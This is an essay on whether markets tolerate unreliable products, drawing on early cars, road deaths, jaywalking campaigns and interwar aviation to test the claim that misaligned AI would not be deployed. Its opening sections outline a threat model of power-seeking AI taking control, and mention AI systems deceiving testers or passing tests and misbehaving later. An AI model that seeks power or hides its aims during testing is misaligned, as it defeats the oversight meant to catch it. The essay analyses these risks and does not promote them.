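# Market tolerance of unreliable technology and what it implies for the deployment of AI

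## The claim that unreliable AI would not be deployed

Market tolerance of unreliable technology is the willingness of buyers, and of the firms that sell to them, to keep using products that sometimes fail. It varies greatly by product. Many people put up with a word processor that crashes once a month, but few would board an airliner with the same record. The subject has entered the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) because several writers use it to argue that nobody wants an unreliable AI system, so companies will fix it or drop it before it can do much harm.

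### Who makes the claim

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the fullest version of the argument that unreliable AI would not be deployed, though Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion. He argues that advanced AI could end human control of the world, and considers why anyone would use such a system. He points out that people don't necessarily use a technology unsafely just because it is hard to make safe, since they adjust their behavior to the safety that engineers have achieved. If nobody could build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would avoid flying, at least after the first accidents, rather than die in crashes all the time. If developers could not give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, we would see "lots of difficulties making profitable house-cleaning robots" rather than large numbers of cats killed by robots. He adds that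 firms lose a lot of money when their products fail badly, as Boeing did when crashes of its 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

Carlsmith believes he heard the robot example from Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) interviewed about the case for AI risk in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Garfinkel explains why the robot would never reach the shops. In his version, a developer trains it by trial and error, with a score that rises as dust disappears. The score leaves out everything else the owner cares about, so the robot throws away dusty valuables and rips open a couch cushion to get at the dust inside. The developer sees this in testing and has no saleable product until somebody works out how to train a robot on what owners want, which is largely the same work as making it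 safe.

The state of the robotics industry in 2026 partly fits this account. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* finds that robots that mainly need to navigate, such as those that deliver food or move goods around warehouses, are in commercial use, while robots for most household tasks are not. However, cost and slowness could explain that gap as easily as bad objectives could.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, imagined a domestic robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and puts the cat in the oven. After one or two such incidents, he said in the Quanta Magazine interview *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), people would lose confidence and stop buying the robots. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that if a single robot fails to understand that the cat's sentimental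 value exceeds its nutritional value, the whole industry "will be out of business". He concluded in a 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, that makers have a huge incentive to get human values right long before superintelligent machines arrive. Even so, most of his work on the subject concerns the danger of machines with the wrong objectives, and in the 2015 interview he said he did not know whether systems that behave well would continue to do so as they became more intelligent.

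The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to claiming outright that unreliable AI would not be deployed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that people will keep control of advanced AI, mainly because market forces will discourage poorly controlled AI as "too error prone to make business sense". They think regulation should reinforce what the market already encourages. Before an organization lets a system make consequential decisions, they argue, the system has to perform reliably in less critical work, and a system that takes orders too literally will fail there. For example, if a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal, its operators will shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the median outcome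 they expect, and they exclude military AI from their analysis.

### The argument that the claim would block

If true, the claim would undermine one step of a well-known argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith sets out the argument in six steps, all of them by 2070. First, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power (scientific research, business strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would let them do. Second, firms and governments have strong incentives to build and use such systems. Third, it is much harder to build a system that would never seek power in ways its makers did not intend than to build one that would do so in some situations but still looks attractive to use. Fourth, some systems with this flaw are deployed and do seek power, causing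 more than $1 trillion of damage. Fifth, the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control. Sixth, this loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% in May 2022. The claim about unreliable AI bears on the fourth step. If nobody wanted a system that would seek power against its makers' wishes, no such system would be deployed on purpose, and the last two steps would not follow.

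### Deployment, reliability and misalignment

Deployment means moving a system from development and testing into use where it affects the world. Carlsmith treats it as a single moment, like a product launch, but he admits that it often comes in stages. OpenAI, for example, first gave some people early access to its language model GPT-3 and then opened a limited service that it still controlled. Carlsmith also allows for a system that breaks out of its test environment. Buyers' reluctance can prevent a deliberate release but not an escape of this kind.

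Reliability is how often a product does what its makers and users intend under the conditions in which people use it, so it depends on those conditions as much as on the product. Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, made a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed highly accurate in internal validation. In hospitals, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs recorded whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in validation the tool was relying partly on physicians' own diagnoses. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why complex models spread slowly where safety is at stake, but it fits their argument awkwardly because hospitals did use the tool.

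Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims its makers and users did not intend, as opposed to a random fault. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same distinction, in which a misaligned system works as designed or commanded and the problem is in the design or command. Of the two stock examples, the plane that crashes is unreliable, while the robot that cooks the cat is misaligned, though its grip, eyesight and cooking may all work properly.

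The claim conflates unreliability with misalignment. That is reasonable for a shopper, because a product that kills the cat does the same harm whichever defect is responsible, but it is risky for anyone forecasting what will reach the market. A part that wears out fails at about the same rate in testing as in use if the conditions match, so enough testing will reveal the rate. But a system with the wrong aims may pass every test and misbehave only when it meets a situation or an opportunity that the tests never contained. Much of Carlsmith's reply to the claim rests on that possibility.

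### When an unreliable product is worth using

For a buyer who goes by average results, the decision to use a product that sometimes fails comes down to arithmetic. Let p be the success rate, B the benefit of each success, L the loss from each failure, m the cost of checking the work each time, and u the value of the next best option, such as hiring a cleaner. Using the product pays if

pB − (1 − p)L − m > u

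Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(B + L) > L + m + u. The product is worth using, then, when p is higher than

(L + m + u) / (B + L)

This is the break-even success rate: the success rate above which using an unreliable product beats the next best option.

Suppose a robot's cleaning is worth $20 a visit and each failure, such as a ruined sofa, costs $2,000. These figures are invented. Nobody checks the robot's work, and the alternative is to leave the floor dirty, so m and u are both zero. The break-even success rate is 2,000/2,020, or 99.0%. One failure wipes out the gain from a hundred good visits, so a robot that cleans once a week has to go almost two years between failures, on average, to break even. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time would lose its owner an average of $81 a visit.

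Most of that strictness comes from the size of L. The bar drops quickly as failures get cheaper:

| Loss per failure (L) | Break-even rate, no alternative (u = 0) | Break-even rate, alternative worth $5 (u = 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2,000 | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| $200 | 90.9% | 93.2% |
| $20 | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| $2 | 9.1% | 31.8% |

A robot breaks even if it succeeds on half its visits when a failure costs $20, or on one in eleven when a failure costs $2. A decent alternative raises the break-even success rate mainly where failures are cheap. It more than triples the rate in the table's bottom row and barely changes it in the top row.

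Owners can also pay for checking to make failures cheaper. Suppose the owner stays in the room, at a cost of $5 a visit, and always stops the robot before it makes anything worse than a $20 mess. The break-even rate falls from 99.0% to 62.5%, so a robot too clumsy to leave alone in the house may now be worth having. If m and u together exceed B, however, the break-even rate passes 100% and no robot is good enough.

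The buyer applies this rule using his own p and L, and both can be wrong from everyone else's point of view. He acts on the success rate he believes in, as the hospitals presumably did with the sepsis tool. Carlsmith lists several things that shape such beliefs, including how much effort people put into testing, the quality of the tests, and deception by the AI system itself. The buyer's L includes only the losses that fall on him. Carlsmith draws a comparison with carbon emissions, where the emitter bears little of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed by cutting safety, partly because customers could not easily judge how safe a product was, until regulators made the companies bear the cost. They add that harm from social media feeds is much harder to trace to a product than harm from a vehicle. In all these cases, the buyer's break-even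 rate can be well below the success rate at which the product does more good than harm.

Russell's version of the claim requires a far higher success rate than the rule does. If 10,000 households each ran the robot once a week at the break-even success rate of 99.0%, there would be about 5,100 disasters a year in 520,000 visits, and the households would on average be no worse off than with dirty floors. If one cooked cat would end the industry, makers would have to keep the expected number of incidents below one a year, which takes a success rate above 99.9998%. So "people do not buy products that fail" can mean either that buyers weigh average gains against average losses or that a single vivid incident frightens everybody off. The first reading permits a failure rate thousands of times higher than the second.

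### What an argument from precedent needs

The arithmetic doesn't settle which reading describes real buyers, so the obvious place to look is the record of earlier products. Carlsmith already appeals to precedent with the example of planes, as do Narayanan and Kapoor with their evidence from driverless cars. An argument from precedent needs cases that are similar to AI, a fair sample of them, and a reason why the similarity matters.

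The similarity of two products here depends mainly on how much harm a failure does and who bears it, whether anyone can easily check the work, what else the buyer could use, and whether the buyer knows the success rate. Appearance and materials matter little. A car and a chatbot could therefore be more similar than two AI systems built on the same model, if one of those systems drafts letters and the other doses patients.

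A fair sample of flawed products is hard to get. Those that succeeded are easy to remember because people kept using them, while those that nobody bought tend to be forgotten, so a list of famous technologies will overstate how much buyers tolerate. Disasters have the opposite effect, because people remember a spectacular failure long after they forget the many minor ones that customers tolerated.

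The value of a case also depends on which form of the claim it is meant to test. One popular product that often failed refutes the claim that nobody buys such products, but it is almost no evidence against the more careful claim that people avoid products when the losses from failures exceed the gains from successes. That claim is little more than the adoption rule in words. The useful cases show what buyers counted as a loss and what they left out.

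If people accepted faults in an earlier product because the faults did them little harm, the precedent applies to AI whose faults do its users little harm, and probably not to other AI. The inference is weakest for misaligned AI. Buyers learned about bad bearings and software bugs because the bearings seized and the programs crashed, often visibly. Their response to those faults is a guide to how they would respond to misaligned AI only if they also discover the misalignment while they can still stop using the product.

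## How early cars spread despite breakdowns and deaths

Early American cars broke down constantly and killed many people, but sales grew anyway. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) lists 8,000 registered motor vehicles in the United States in 1900, 468,500 in 1910 and 9.2 million in 1920. Breakdowns and deaths should be considered separately because they affected different people. A breakdown was the owner's problem, and the owner could allow for it before buying, but when a car ran over a child, most of the loss fell on a family that had no say in the purchase.

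### Cars that broke down

Drivers started early gasoline cars with a hand crank, which could kick back hard enough to break a wrist if the engine fired too soon. *The Road to the Model T* (Wells, 2007), a history of early American car design that draws heavily on magazines of the time, reports that these cars were also noisy and smelly, shook violently, stalled easily and needed frequent adjustment and repair. Some of the cheap high-wheeled models that farmers bought later in the decade vibrated so badly that nuts came loose and joints broke.

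Tires were another weak point, and punctures were common on every make. The historian Gijs Mom's study of why early electric cars failed, *Das ‚Scheitern‘ des frühen Elektromobils (1895-1925)* (1997), reports that by 1907 tires had not kept up with the speeds of new cars.

Makers and motor clubs tried to reassure buyers with long public trials. From 1905 to 1913 the American Automobile Association ran the Glidden Tours, in which drivers covered long distances on ordinary roads to show that their cars could finish. In Britain in 1907, a new gasoline car covered 14,000 miles in 40 days with a judge from the Royal Automobile Club on board. He recorded no breakdowns apart from punctures, according to a history of maintenance on the website Books in Progress. Demonstration cars like this one showed what was possible, but the owner of a cheap runabout on muddy American roads could expect much worse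 reliability.

After most of these failures, the owner could undo or pay for the damage, repair the car and drive on. That made the failures tolerable, but it doesn't explain why buyers put up with them when a more dependable kind of car was on sale.

### Why gasoline cars beat electric ones

American makers built 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 gasoline cars in 1900, which gave gasoline only 22% of output. Wells finds that writers of the day considered electric cars, which needed no crank, the cleanest, quietest, most reliable and simplest to operate of the three. Gasoline cars nevertheless took the lead in 1903 and dominated the market within a few years. This counts against the view that buyers insist on reliability, and historians disagree about why gasoline won.

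The older explanation is that gasoline was the better technology. John Rae called its victory "survival of the fittest" and James Flink judged the gasoline engine "vastly superior" to its rivals. They had some grounds for this, since an electric car around 1900 went about 25 miles on a charge, needed a special charging station and performed poorly on hills and rough roads. A gasoline car could get through mud, sand and snow. Wells objects that "fittest" has no fixed meaning, since Americans in 1900 did not agree on what a car was for. Kirsch, in *The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History*, also denies that one technology is superior regardless of its setting. He describes a system America might have had, in which gasoline and electric vehicles each supplied a different kind of transport.

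Mom argues that the first buyers of gasoline cars wanted an "adventure machine". They came from the sport of cycling and enjoyed speed, touring and repairs, the last of which Mom later called "the adventure of tinkering". The English motorist T. G. Chambers wrote in 1907 that the gasoline engine's fascination was "largely due to its imperfections and its eccentricities". He found electric cars too simple to be fun, and predicted that once every car ran with "monotonous certainty" the amateur would move on to balloons and airships. For an owner like Chambers, a minor breakdown was almost no loss, and some breakdowns were part of the appeal.

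Other people needed a car that would reliably get them to their destination. The magazine *Horseless Age* surveyed doctors in 1901 and 1903 and found that most preferred steam. Some, however, had bought two cars, an electric one for emergencies because it was reliable and a gasoline one that they could also take on weekend trips. These doctors demanded much more reliability when a breakdown might lead to a patient's death than when it would only disrupt a leisure trip.

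Electric cars were easy to start and drive, but their batteries could wear out too fast for a taxi business to be profitable. Between 1896 and 1900, companies in London, Paris and several American cities tried to run fleets of electric taxis, and all these ventures failed as taxi services. Mom mainly blames the batteries, whose fragile lead plates could not survive rough paving and constant use. Better batteries later removed much of the problem. About 80 electric taxis worked in Amsterdam between 1909 and 1926, and American businesses at one point ran some 12,000 electric trucks.

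The electric trucks never spread far beyond large fleets. Small firms hesitated to pay the large upfront cost of a charging station and trained staff, and Mom writes that they preferred to risk a gasoline truck that was demonstrably less reliable. Their choice is better evidence that the market tolerated unreliability than Chambers's hobby is, since the owner of a small delivery business presumably took no pleasure in breakdowns.

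Wells thinks the idea of the car as an adventure machine explains only part of the American market, the rich men who bought fast touring cars in the style of the 1901 Mercedes. Many other buyers wanted a cheap replacement for a horse, and they chose small gasoline runabouts or high-wheelers priced from as little as $250. These were unglamorous and not very reliable, but they could handle country roads and did a horse's work well enough. Ford's Model T later appealed to both groups. It cost $850 when it appeared in 1908 and $298 in 1923, when it made up almost 55% of American car production.

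A more recent explanation for why electric cars lost out is that few places outside the cities had electricity. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, studied more than 36,000 American car models from 1895 to 1942. They explain in Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles* that electric cars cost more, but not relative to their performance, and that by the 1910s they averaged about 90 miles on a charge. In their simulations, a grid that spread 15 or 20 years earlier would have tipped the balance toward electric cars, especially in large cities. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, a comment on the study, puts electric cars' possible market share at 68–79% if the grid had come 20 years earlier. These figures depend heavily on the simulation model. Mom thinks that for trucks the limited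 grid mattered less than small customers' reluctance to invest in charging.

Many buyers chose gasoline cars even when they had to start them with a crank. Mom points out that the Model T had no electric starter until 1919, when private electric cars had almost disappeared. The starter therefore can't fully explain why gasoline cars beat electric ones, though it is popularly given the credit because it removed the crank, and with it a main advantage of electric cars. Mom accepts that the starter, which Cadillac made standard on its 1912 models, hurt sales of luxurious electric cars for the city.

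In all of these accounts, buyers accepted more breakdowns in return for something that electric cars did not offer, which the adoption rule allows for. Suppose, with invented figures, that an electric car makes city trips worth $2 each and fails on 2% of them, while a gasoline car makes country trips worth $4 each and fails on 20%. If each failure costs the owner $5, he gains an average of $1.86 a trip from the electric car and $2.20 from the gasoline car, even though the gasoline car breaks down ten times as often. If each failure costs $50, as it might for a doctor on an emergency call, he still gains 96 cents a trip from the electric car but loses $6.80 a trip with the gasoline car.

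### Cars that killed

The Federal Highway Administration's figures for road deaths go back to 1900. The last column below shows the number of registered vehicles per death.

| Year | Registered vehicles | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles | Vehicles per death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 | 8,000 | 36 | 36.00 | 222 |
| 1907 | 143,200 | 581 | 40.35 | 246 |
| 1921 | 10,493,666 | 13,253 | 24.08 | 792 |
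| 1937 | 30,058,892 | 37,819 | 14.00 | 795 |
| 1966 | 93,949,852 | 50,894 | 5.50 | 1,846 |
| 2024 | 297,525,836 | 39,254 | 1.19 | 7,580 |

In 1907, one person died on American roads for about every 246 registered vehicles. At that rate, about 1.2 million people would have died in 2024 instead of 39,254.

Death rates per mile are much less reliable for the early years than for later ones. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, 1923 was the first year for which anyone estimated how far Americans drove, so the mileages for earlier years must have been estimated later. Even for 1923, the council gives a rate of 18.65 deaths per 100 million miles and the Federal Highway Administration gives 21.02. The older figures imply that the average vehicle covered 12,500 miles in 1900 and about 10,100 in 1907, but only about 5,200 in 1921. The cars of 1907, with their punctures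 and repairs, are unlikely to have gone almost twice as far as those of 1921. If they went the same distance, the true rate for 1907 was about 77 deaths per 100 million miles rather than 40. Deaths per registered vehicle are a safer guide, though registration was also patchy in those years.

Cars became more dangerous during their first boom, as measured by deaths per registered vehicle, which rose by about a fifth between 1904 and 1909. The number of vehicles grew more than fivefold over the same period, and there is no sign in these figures that deaths put buyers off.

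One reason early cars spread despite the deaths they caused is that most of the people they killed in cities were not riding in them. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007), a history of the conflict between motorists and pedestrians, reports that pedestrians made up about three out of four city traffic deaths in the 1920s. Norton estimated that half of the pedestrians killed were under 18 (University of Virginia, 2006). He puts all road deaths from 1920 to 1929 at probably well over 210,000, while the federal figures add up to about 200,000.

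These pedestrian deaths are bystander harm, meaning harm to people who neither bought nor used the product, so they hardly enter the buyer's L. In 1921 there was one death for every 792 vehicles. If pedestrians had made up the same share of deaths everywhere as they did in cities, though their share was probably lower in the countryside, about one person would have died inside a car that year for every 3,200 vehicles. On that assumption, the owner's risk was about a quarter of the danger that his car created.

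### Whether the public tolerated the deaths

Buyers kept buying cars despite the danger, but many other people did not tolerate it. City residents in 1920 still thought of the street as a place for walking, talking and children's games, and when a car hit someone they generally blamed the driver. Safety parades included floats depicting cars as killer demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to children who had died in the streets. Norton's article *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, adapted from his book, describes a reader of the *St. Louis Star* who wanted an "antiautomobile league".

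The courts mostly sided with pedestrians. A Chicago judge ruled in 1913 that the streets "belong to the city, not to the automobilists". Ten years later, a safety expert complained that juries made the car owner pay almost regardless of who was at fault. These damages shifted part of the loss back onto owners, which should have made cars less attractive, but evidently not by enough to stop the boom.

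Governments also tried to hold cars to the speed of horses. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was 10 miles an hour. Cincinnati adopted a downtown limit of 8 miles an hour in 1917, and motorists generally ignored it. Since the police could not enforce such limits, some people wanted cars to have governors, devices that stop an engine from driving a car above a set speed. In a 1926 survey of police chiefs, 318 wanted their cities to require governors and 161 did not.

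In Cincinnati, a citizens' committee proposed requiring every car in the city to have a governor that limited it to 25 miles an hour. About 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for the measure, which went to a vote. Norton dates the petitions to 1923, although Cincinnati Magazine reports that the committee announced its signature drive in June 1922. The measure's only donor, a manufacturer named Walter Pentlarge who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915, gave $1,392.66. Opponents raised $7,365.50 from about 2,200 individuals and companies. They warned in advertisements that the law would build a wall around the city and ruin its trade. They also objected that drivers could exceed the limit by coasting downhill in neutral.

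In November 1923 the voters rejected the governors by 92,427 to 14,012. There were a third as many yes votes as signatures on the petition, so if the signatures were genuine, at least two thirds of the signers did not vote for the measure. Some may never have supported it much, since signing a petition takes little effort. Others may have changed their minds during the campaign or stayed at home.

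### The invention of jaywalking

The campaign for speed governors frightened the car industry and the motor clubs. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had already warned that bad publicity over accidents could lead to almost unbearable restrictions on cars. He proposed persuading people that "the streets are made for vehicles to run upon". After Cincinnati, the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major car maker except Ford, took up the same work nationally.

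The chamber's main tool was a news service. It sent newspapers blank accident report forms, decided for itself from the completed forms who had been at fault, and sent the papers its statistics. George Graham, who ran the effort, told colleagues that "pedestrians must be educated to know that automobiles have rights". Before the first forms came back, he announced that most accidents would turn out to be the pedestrian's fault. By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed that it was fashionable to blame 70 to 90% of accidents on jaywalkers. He suspected that this was meant to hide the industry's own failings.

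The word "jaywalker" was part of the campaign. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a "jay walker" was at first someone who did not know how to walk in a city and got in the way of other pedestrians. Motorists extended the word to anyone who crossed the street away from the corner. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling pedestrians that they were jaywalking, San Francisco put offenders through mock trials in the street, and at a New York safety parade a Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 119 articles that used some form of the word up to 1922, and 124 in 1924 alone.

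Los Angeles found an effective way to enforce the new rules. A committee dominated by car interests commissioned the city's 1925 traffic ordinance, which required downtown pedestrians to use crosswalks and obey signals. At first, instead of arresting most offenders, the police blew whistles at them so that bystanders would stare and laugh. Other cities copied the ordinance. Norton argues that by 1930 most people agreed, some grudgingly, that streets were mainly for cars.

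The car industry reduced opposition to cars partly by changing what people counted as a fault in them. By a few years after 1920, many readers blamed careless walking for deaths that newspapers in 1920 would have blamed on the car. Its campaign may also have saved lives, since people who look before crossing are safer, whoever has the right of way.

### The case that people chose cars

Norton concludes that the change was not "the choice of a democratic majority, or the product of a free market". Other historians disagree. Scott Bottles wrote that "the public decided" to favor cars over mass transit in Los Angeles, and Rae wrote of Americans' love affair with cars. On this reading, people weighed the deaths against the benefits of cars and decided the benefits mattered more.

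The Cincinnati vote is good evidence for that view. The measure lost by more than six to one before the industry's national news campaign had begun, so the campaign cannot explain the result. Spending does not easily explain it either. Opponents outspent supporters by about five to one, but both sums were small, and supporters spent slightly more per vote received. The city's labor council and academy of medicine, neither of which sold cars, also opposed the measure. Nationally, the number of vehicles almost tripled between 1920 and 1929, to 26.7 million, while newspapers were full of accident reports, so nearly all buyers must have known that cars killed people.

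But Cincinnati's voters were deciding only whether their city should adopt one remedy. A voter could want safer streets and still oppose a device that failed on hills and that every visitor would have to install. The vote also excluded some of the people at risk. If Norton's estimate is right, half of the pedestrians who died were too young to vote. The sales figures reflect the views of even fewer people, because buyers didn't need their neighbors' consent.

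Norton probably goes too far in denying that a majority chose cars, at least in Cincinnati, where a majority clearly refused to slow them down. He shows more convincingly that many people objected before they gave way, and that an organized industry worked hard to make them do so. The later calm does not show that everyone who bore the risk had found it acceptable.

The deaths are stronger evidence than the breakdowns against the claim that unreliable AI would not be deployed. People kept buying cars even though cars killed about one person a year for every 246 vehicles, and the courts, the newspapers and low speed limits did not stop them. The car was extraordinarily useful, and buyers probably would not have accepted the same deaths from a less useful product. But developers expect advanced AI to be extraordinarily useful too.

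### The 1966 safety law

For decades after the jaywalking campaign, car makers largely decided for themselves how to design their cars. The death rate still fell, from 14.00 per 100 million miles in 1937 to 4.92 in 1961, but then it began to rise. Annual deaths rose by 40%, from 36,285 in 1961 to 50,894 in 1966, partly because people were driving more. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a bestselling attack on car makers for neglecting safety in their designs.

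In September 1966 President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. The law required the federal government to set minimum safety standards for new vehicles and banned the sale of vehicles that did not meet them. It also required makers to tell owners about safety defects they discovered. The main standards for cars took effect in 1968. They required every new car to have equipment such as seat belts and steering columns that give way in a crash, much of which makers had previously been free to sell as optional extras.

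The mileage death rate fell every year from 1967 to 1976, when it was 3.25, and was down to 1.19 by 2024. People now judge driverless cars against human records like this one. It is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the law. The rate dropped by an average of 3.2% a year between 1921 and 1966, and only slightly faster, by 3.5% a year, over the next 45 years. New highways, lower speed limits after 1973 and campaigns against drunk driving also contributed to the later decline. But the easiest improvements may have come first, in which case the rate would have fallen more slowly after 1966 without the law.

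The federal government gained the power to require safer car designs only after Americans had been buying cars for more than sixty years and had registered 94 million vehicles. The effect of that power is less clear than its timing.

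## Passenger aircraft and the demand for safety

An airline passenger who considers the risk of a crash has to count his own life as part of the loss L. Early cars killed many pedestrians, but plane crashes killed almost nobody except pilots and passengers, as the Aircraft Industries Association of America's statistical handbook *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945) points out. If buyers refuse dangerous products in any market, they should do so in this one, and Carlsmith assumed that people would avoid planes that kept crashing. Most Americans did not fly between the two world wars, but the number who did rose quickly while flying was still much more dangerous per mile than driving.

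### Who flew while flying was dangerous

Military pilots flew under orders. According to the Aircraft Industries Association of America, the Army's air service had one fatal accident for about every 1,700 hours flown in 1921 and about every 5,900 in 1926.

The Post Office began to carry mail by air in May 1918, at first with Army pilots, and hired civilian pilots that August. USPS's *Airmail History in Pictures, 1918–1928* reports that 34 of the about 200 pilots who flew the mail between August 1918 and September 1927 died in crashes. Smithsonian Magazine gives 32 deaths among roughly 230 pilots, so probably about one in six or seven died. One veteran put the chance of engine failure on any given flight at fifty-fifty. The Los Angeles Times' *Daredevils Flew by the Seat of Their Pants, Carried U.S. Mail* (1993) reports that pilots made 6,500 forced landings in the first five years, so most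 of these failures killed nobody.

The Post Office put up with the losses partly because it wanted to show "men of means" that commercial aviation was possible. Private companies took over all the airmail routes by September 1927, and for years most of their income came from mail, which brought in 82.5% of airline revenue in 1931 and still a third in 1939. In fiscal 1932 the Post Office spent $23.8 million on airmail and collected $6.0 million in postage. Boeing's Model 40A, which began flying between San Francisco and Chicago in 1927, carried 1,200 pounds of mail and had a tiny cabin for two passengers.

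Many other people flew for pleasure or on private business. In 1929 aircraft outside the armed forces and the scheduled airlines covered about 110 million miles, five times as many as the airlines. These aircraft had 2.5 times the airlines' death rate per mile, and 457 people died in them. The government nevertheless issued 20,400 student pilot certificates that year, more than in any other year of the 1920s or early 1930s.

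The prediction that people would not fly in planes that crash is false if taken literally, since thousands did, some for pay and some for fun. But few people flew just to get somewhere, and without the mail contracts the airlines might not have survived long enough to become safe.

### When ordinary passengers came

Western Air Express, one of the first American airlines with regular passenger service, carried its first passengers from Los Angeles to Salt Lake City in May 1926, according to RealClearHistory's *FAA Chronological History, From 1926-96* (2020). American airlines carried 5,782 passengers on domestic routes that year. The table below uses the Aircraft Industries Association's figures for later years. The death rates in the fifth column are calculated from the association's counts of deaths and passenger-miles.

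| Year | Passengers | Fare per mile | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million passenger-miles | Miles flown per fatal accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1928 | 47,840 | 11.0 cents | 23 | 177 | 0.9 million |
| 1930 | 374,935 | 8.3 cents | 33 | 39 | 3.6 million |
| 1932 | 474,279 | 6.1 cents | 36 | 28 | 2.9 million |
| 1934 | 461,743 | 5.9 cents | 29 | 15 | 5.1 million |
| 1936 | 1,020,931 | 5.7 cents | 61 | 14 | 8.0 million |
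| 1938 | 1,343,427 | 5.7 cents | 35 | 6.3 | 13.9 million |
| 1940 | 2,959,480 | 5.1 cents | 45 | 3.9 | 36.3 million |

The deaths include crew, so the fifth column overstates the risk to passengers, especially in the early years, when a plane might carry mail and only one or two passengers. TIME's *1.66% Safer* (1930) is a better guide to that risk. It calculated from government accident records that a man who flew 10,000 miles a year on scheduled planes might expect to die in his 282nd year of flying.

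In 1930, an average airline trip of 224 miles carried about a 1 in 12,600 chance of death. Suppose a traveler counted his own death as a loss of $500,000, an invented figure. The risk then cost him about $40 a trip, on top of a fare of about $19. He would fly only if saving time was worth a great deal to him, as it might be to a businessman with an urgent deal to close. By 1940 the average trip was longer and the fare was about $20, but the risk cost him less than $8.

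This arithmetic fits the broad pattern, in which flying became common as it became safer, but it fits the timing less well. Passenger numbers rose almost eightfold between 1928 and 1930, when airlines were having at least one fatal accident every few million miles. They then hardly changed until 1934, although crashes became rarer. Falling fares probably explain much of the boom, and the Depression much of the pause.

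Nor did passengers react strongly when safety got worse. Airline deaths rose from 29 in 1935 to 61 in 1936, while the number of passengers rose by 37%. Growth slowed to 8% in 1937, which might have been a delayed response to the crashes, but the economy also went into recession that year. TIME's *Safety Upstairs* (1940) reported that passengers were no less likely to die per mile flown in 1938 than in 1933. Yet almost three times as many people flew in 1938. By contrast, only nine passengers died in 1939, all of them before April, and the number of passengers rose by 40% that year and 58% the next.

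A crash rate that would horrify modern passengers did not stop the airlines from growing, though it may have kept them small. Even in 1938, American motor vehicles covered almost 500 times as many miles as airline passengers did, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Transportation Indicators for Motor Vehicles and Airlines* (2003). By 1943, airline passengers were about half as likely to die per mile as people in cars, but more than four times as likely as people on trains. No other form of travel was as fast as flying, but people who weren't in a hurry could take the train.

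Passengers were much more patient with cancelled or unfinished flights than with fatal accidents. Airlines completed 87% of their scheduled trips in 1927 and only 90% in 1938, while fatal accidents became about ten times rarer over the same period. Unlike a fatal accident, a cancelled or unfinished trip was recoverable. A stranded passenger could catch a train, and a pilot who turned back in bad weather might have saved the passenger's life.

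### Why the industry asked for regulation

Airlines and plane makers wanted the government to regulate safety rather than leave it to the market. On May 20, 1926, President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act, which created federal regulation of flying. According to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) profile of the law's main author, people with commercial interests in aviation had pushed for safety standards because they feared that uncertified pilots and unregulated planes would lead to disaster. A second history, FAA (2012), adds that industry leaders thought the airplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action.

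The U.S. *Air Commerce Act* (1926) put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of registering aircraft, licensing pilots, certifying that planes were airworthy and investigating accidents. MacCracken, a lawyer and former Army flight instructor, ran the new Aeronautics Branch. His first rules, issued that December, required licenses for every aircraft flown between states for business and for its pilot and mechanics. Anyone who failed to apply faced a $500 fine.

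The young industry understandably wanted regulation. A passenger in 1926 could not tell a safe plane from an unsafe one, and when a careless operator crashed, people probably became more afraid of careful ones too. A government certificate gave passengers a reason to believe in a success rate they could not check. The industry also benefited because the law instructed the government to build and run lights and other navigation aids. The length of lighted airway in the United States rose from about 2,000 miles in 1926 to 15,300 in 1930, at no great cost to the airlines. However, the FAA is describing its own origins, and it has an obvious interest in showing that everybody wanted it to exist.

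Financial concerns again played a part in 1938, when Congress created a stronger and more independent regulator. In 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt's government had cancelled the airlines' mail contracts over suspected favoritism and told the Army to fly the mail, and twelve people died in eleven weeks. The airlines later got the work back, but only on one-year contracts, so their income was uncertain. TIME's *Civil Aeronautics Authority* reported that the industry was delighted with the new regulator.

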